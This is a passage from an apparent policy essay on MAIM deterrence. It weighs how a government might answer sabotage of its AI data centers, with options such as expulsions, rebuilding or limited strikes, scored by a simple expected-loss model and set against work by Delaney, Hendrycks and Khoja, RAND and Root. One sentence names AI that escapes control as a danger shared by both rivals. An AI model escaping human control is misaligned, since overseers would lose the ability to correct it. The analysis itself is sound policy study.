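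The mildest replies are also less dangerous than the objection implies. Expulsions have long led to more expulsions and seldom to anything worse. With these numbers, choosing expulsions over silence raises the chance of a new strike by three percentage points, which adds 1.2 points of expected loss at L = 40. Silence is also risky, because an opposition that calls the government cowardly for long enough may push it into a larger strike than it would have needed in the first week. The case for doing nothing is strongest when few people know about the attack, as with malware that corrupts a training run.

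### Would a great power hold back?

Unlike Syria in 2007, the United States and China could each retaliate with enormous force for the loss of a data center, and critics of MAIM doubt that either would choose a more limited response.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that this fear could deter the sabotage itself. They read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data center would probably be even more dangerous, so China's leaders might prefer to let the United States pull ahead. They also describe a strategy for a state that refuses to accept MAIM. The state would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI projects, and make it difficult for rivals to see their progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits.

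In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI). ASI would surpass people in every strategically important field. If China does expect that, he estimates a 60% chance that it delays the American effort by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, he estimates a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

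He expects Washington to back down because American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because China might agree to slow its own AI work in exchange. But hawks could portray any concession as submission, and the United States might keep developing AI in underground or scattered data centers. The remaining 40% therefore includes stubborn rebuilding as well as massive retaliation.

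A president could expel Chinese officials in public and negotiate a slowdown in private, a reply that falls outside Delaney's choice between backing down and risking war. Delaney notes that Washington could avoid appearing to surrender by saying it had slowed down because of its own safety worries. Expelling officials the same week would make that story easier to tell at home.

Other critics worry about the threat of sabotage as well as the reply to it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND, a US research organization. Their main objections, which Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, are that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that both would be watching for an ill-defined moment of danger, in "a hair-trigger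 balance of AI terror." *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if states protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only missiles would be left to enforce MAIM, and firing them at a data center could lead to nuclear escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. Unlike nuclear deterrence, they argue, MAIM needs only a rival that will disable a threatening project, whether or not anyone retaliates or can prove who did it. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They see a state that pursues total dominance through AI as the coercive party and sabotage in response as self-defense, and they expect governments to accept this as they come to understand the stakes. They also say that much of the danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM, which at least offers a ladder of mild steps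 that lets both sides talk before anyone fires a missile.

MAIM's defenders are right that a saboteur's motive doesn't depend on retaliation, but its decision to act does, because it has to consider what happens afterward. To argue that vague limits can deter, they note that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that nobody has tested where the line is. If Washington counted its largest data centers as critical infrastructure, the same vague threat would deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

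Iran is also a less reassuring comparison now than when Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025, between that June's bombing and the 2026 war. And because Iran had no nuclear weapons, its restraint is weak evidence of what China or the United States would do.

The language that MAIM's proponents use can hide a disagreement about who started the conflict. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay that presents MAIM to general readers, says that a destabilizing AI project "will provoke retaliation." This treats the project as the offense and the sabotage as retaliation, but the country that loses its data center will see the sabotage as the first attack. The two governments will then also disagree about which side should stop.

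*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests that good intentions might not be enough to prevent sabotage. It models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, yet both sides choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes to the model makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. On this account, a symbolic reply can calm a particular quarrel but does not change the payoffs that favor sabotage.

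Nobody knows whether a great power would hold back, and a public promise of massive retaliation makes restraint harder. The promise might prevent an attack. But if the attack comes anyway, a government that answers with expulsions has failed to carry out an explicit threat, and the surveys in China and the United States suggest that people punish that more than they punish restraint with no threat behind it. Credibility is also a problem, since few rivals would believe that Washington would start a war over one burned building. Kreps and colleagues, in their edited volume, call credibility a central challenge when attacks are limited or deniable.

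The debate also affects how an attacker interprets hardened facilities. Mazarr wants states to hide, disperse and harden their AI systems so that nobody expects a first strike to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They think that if a state refuses transparency and negotiation and fortifies its project anyway, its rivals could take that as confirmation of hostile intent. The same fortification could therefore make another attack less likely from one attacker and more likely from another. A state that has been attacked should find out which view its attacker holds before it starts building.

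### Combining replies

A second step is worth adding only if it reduces the penalty at home (D) by more than it raises the expected loss. At L = 40, each extra percentage point of risk raises that loss by 0.4 points, so a step that adds five percentage points of risk has to cut D by more than 2 points.

Whether the government should combine expulsions with a pledge to rebuild depends on what the pledge covers. Expulsions and a pledge to rebuild everything might together bring D down to 4. If their risks simply add up, p is 0.22 and the total cost at L = 40 is 12.8, worse than 9.8 for expulsions alone. If the pledge covers only payments, maps and hospital records, and adds just three percentage points to the risk of expulsions, the total cost is 8, lower than for any single reply in the table.

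Expulsions should usually come first, because they give the government time to learn what the attacker wanted. This matters most for rebuilding, whose p could be 0.15 or 0.40 depending on the attacker's aim. If the attacker ignores the site while engineers restore email and banking, the government can consider replacing the AI cluster. If drones return as soon as power is restored, the government finds out before it has lost any new chips.

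Spreading steps over months conflicts with the advice to finish everything at once, because a series of steps can look like a campaign. The government can reduce that risk by announcing all the hostile steps together. On the first day it names the attacker, says truthfully whether anyone died, expels the attacker's military attaché and suspected spies, and promises to restore essential services. Anything that happens months later should look like ordinary construction.

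The wording can also help answer the objection that mild replies invite more attacks. A government can say that it considers the matter closed unless it is attacked again, and that it would respond to another attack more severely. This gives the attacker reason to stop and not to start again. The statement should not specify the harsher response. The threat will also be more credible if the country keeps forces that could carry it out, as Mazarr recommends in arguing that an attacker should never expect to get away with an attack.

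If the government has decided on a limited strike, it should expel diplomats the same day and then declare the matter closed. Shutting the embassies before the strike would look like preparation for war.

A showcase release is the hardest option to fit into a sequence, because its timing depends on when the product is ready. An ordinary launch later in the year can still raise public morale if no minister presents it as retaliation.

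### Deaths, doubt, allies and nuclear weapons

Deaths in the first attack make every mild reply less acceptable. Suppose they double all the values of D. The break-even point between the limited strike and expulsions then moves from about 28 to about 56, so at L = 40 the strike again has the lowest total, at 14 against 16.8. This fairly describes the pressure a cabinet would feel, but it doesn't prove that the strike would be wise. A government in mourning can ask allies to join the expulsions, or use the courts to pursue the people who ordered the attack. It should probably leave out the new chatbot, because a product launch or an early ribbon-cutting looks callous when people have died.

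Doubt about who carried out the attack changes the ranking in the other direction. RAND starts a crisis exercise called "Robot Insurgency" with this problem, asking players to advise the US president on a massive cyberattack that the government is struggling to attribute. If there is a 30% chance that the government suspects the wrong state, and bombing an innocent country carries a penalty of 20 points, the limited strike's total at L = 10 rises by 6, from 4.5 to 10.5. Expelling the wrong diplomats might carry a penalty of 2 points, which adds only 0.6. Rebuilding and a showcase release get no added penalty because neither requires the government to name an attacker, and at L = 10 rebuilding now has the lowest total, 6.5.

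Allies can make a small reply look large, as they did for Britain in 2018, but they can also make it look like two replies. To avoid that, the governments should agree on one list of measures and issue one statement that the list is complete. An ally that has its own reasons for wanting revenge is a bad partner for this, even if its support is welcome at first.

Nuclear weapons mainly increase L. If a new strike could start an exchange that ends in nuclear use, even 200 is a modest value for L. At 200, the totals are 20 for words, 21 for expulsions and 52 for the limited strike, so the penalty at home hardly affects the choice. The weapons may also make the attacker more careful, which would reduce p for every reply. Delaney observes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a nuclear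 state can counter coercion over something vital by raising the risk of nuclear war. A rival that knows this has reason to stop early, but it may also fear that the struck state will raise the risk first.

Choosing a low-value target takes far more care in such a crisis. Destroying a radar that belongs to a system for warning of nuclear attack could look like the start of one, even if the radar is isolated and has no crew. The same is true of a communications relay that also serves missile forces. If the struck state can't rule out that a target has such a role, it should leave the target alone and expel a diplomat instead.
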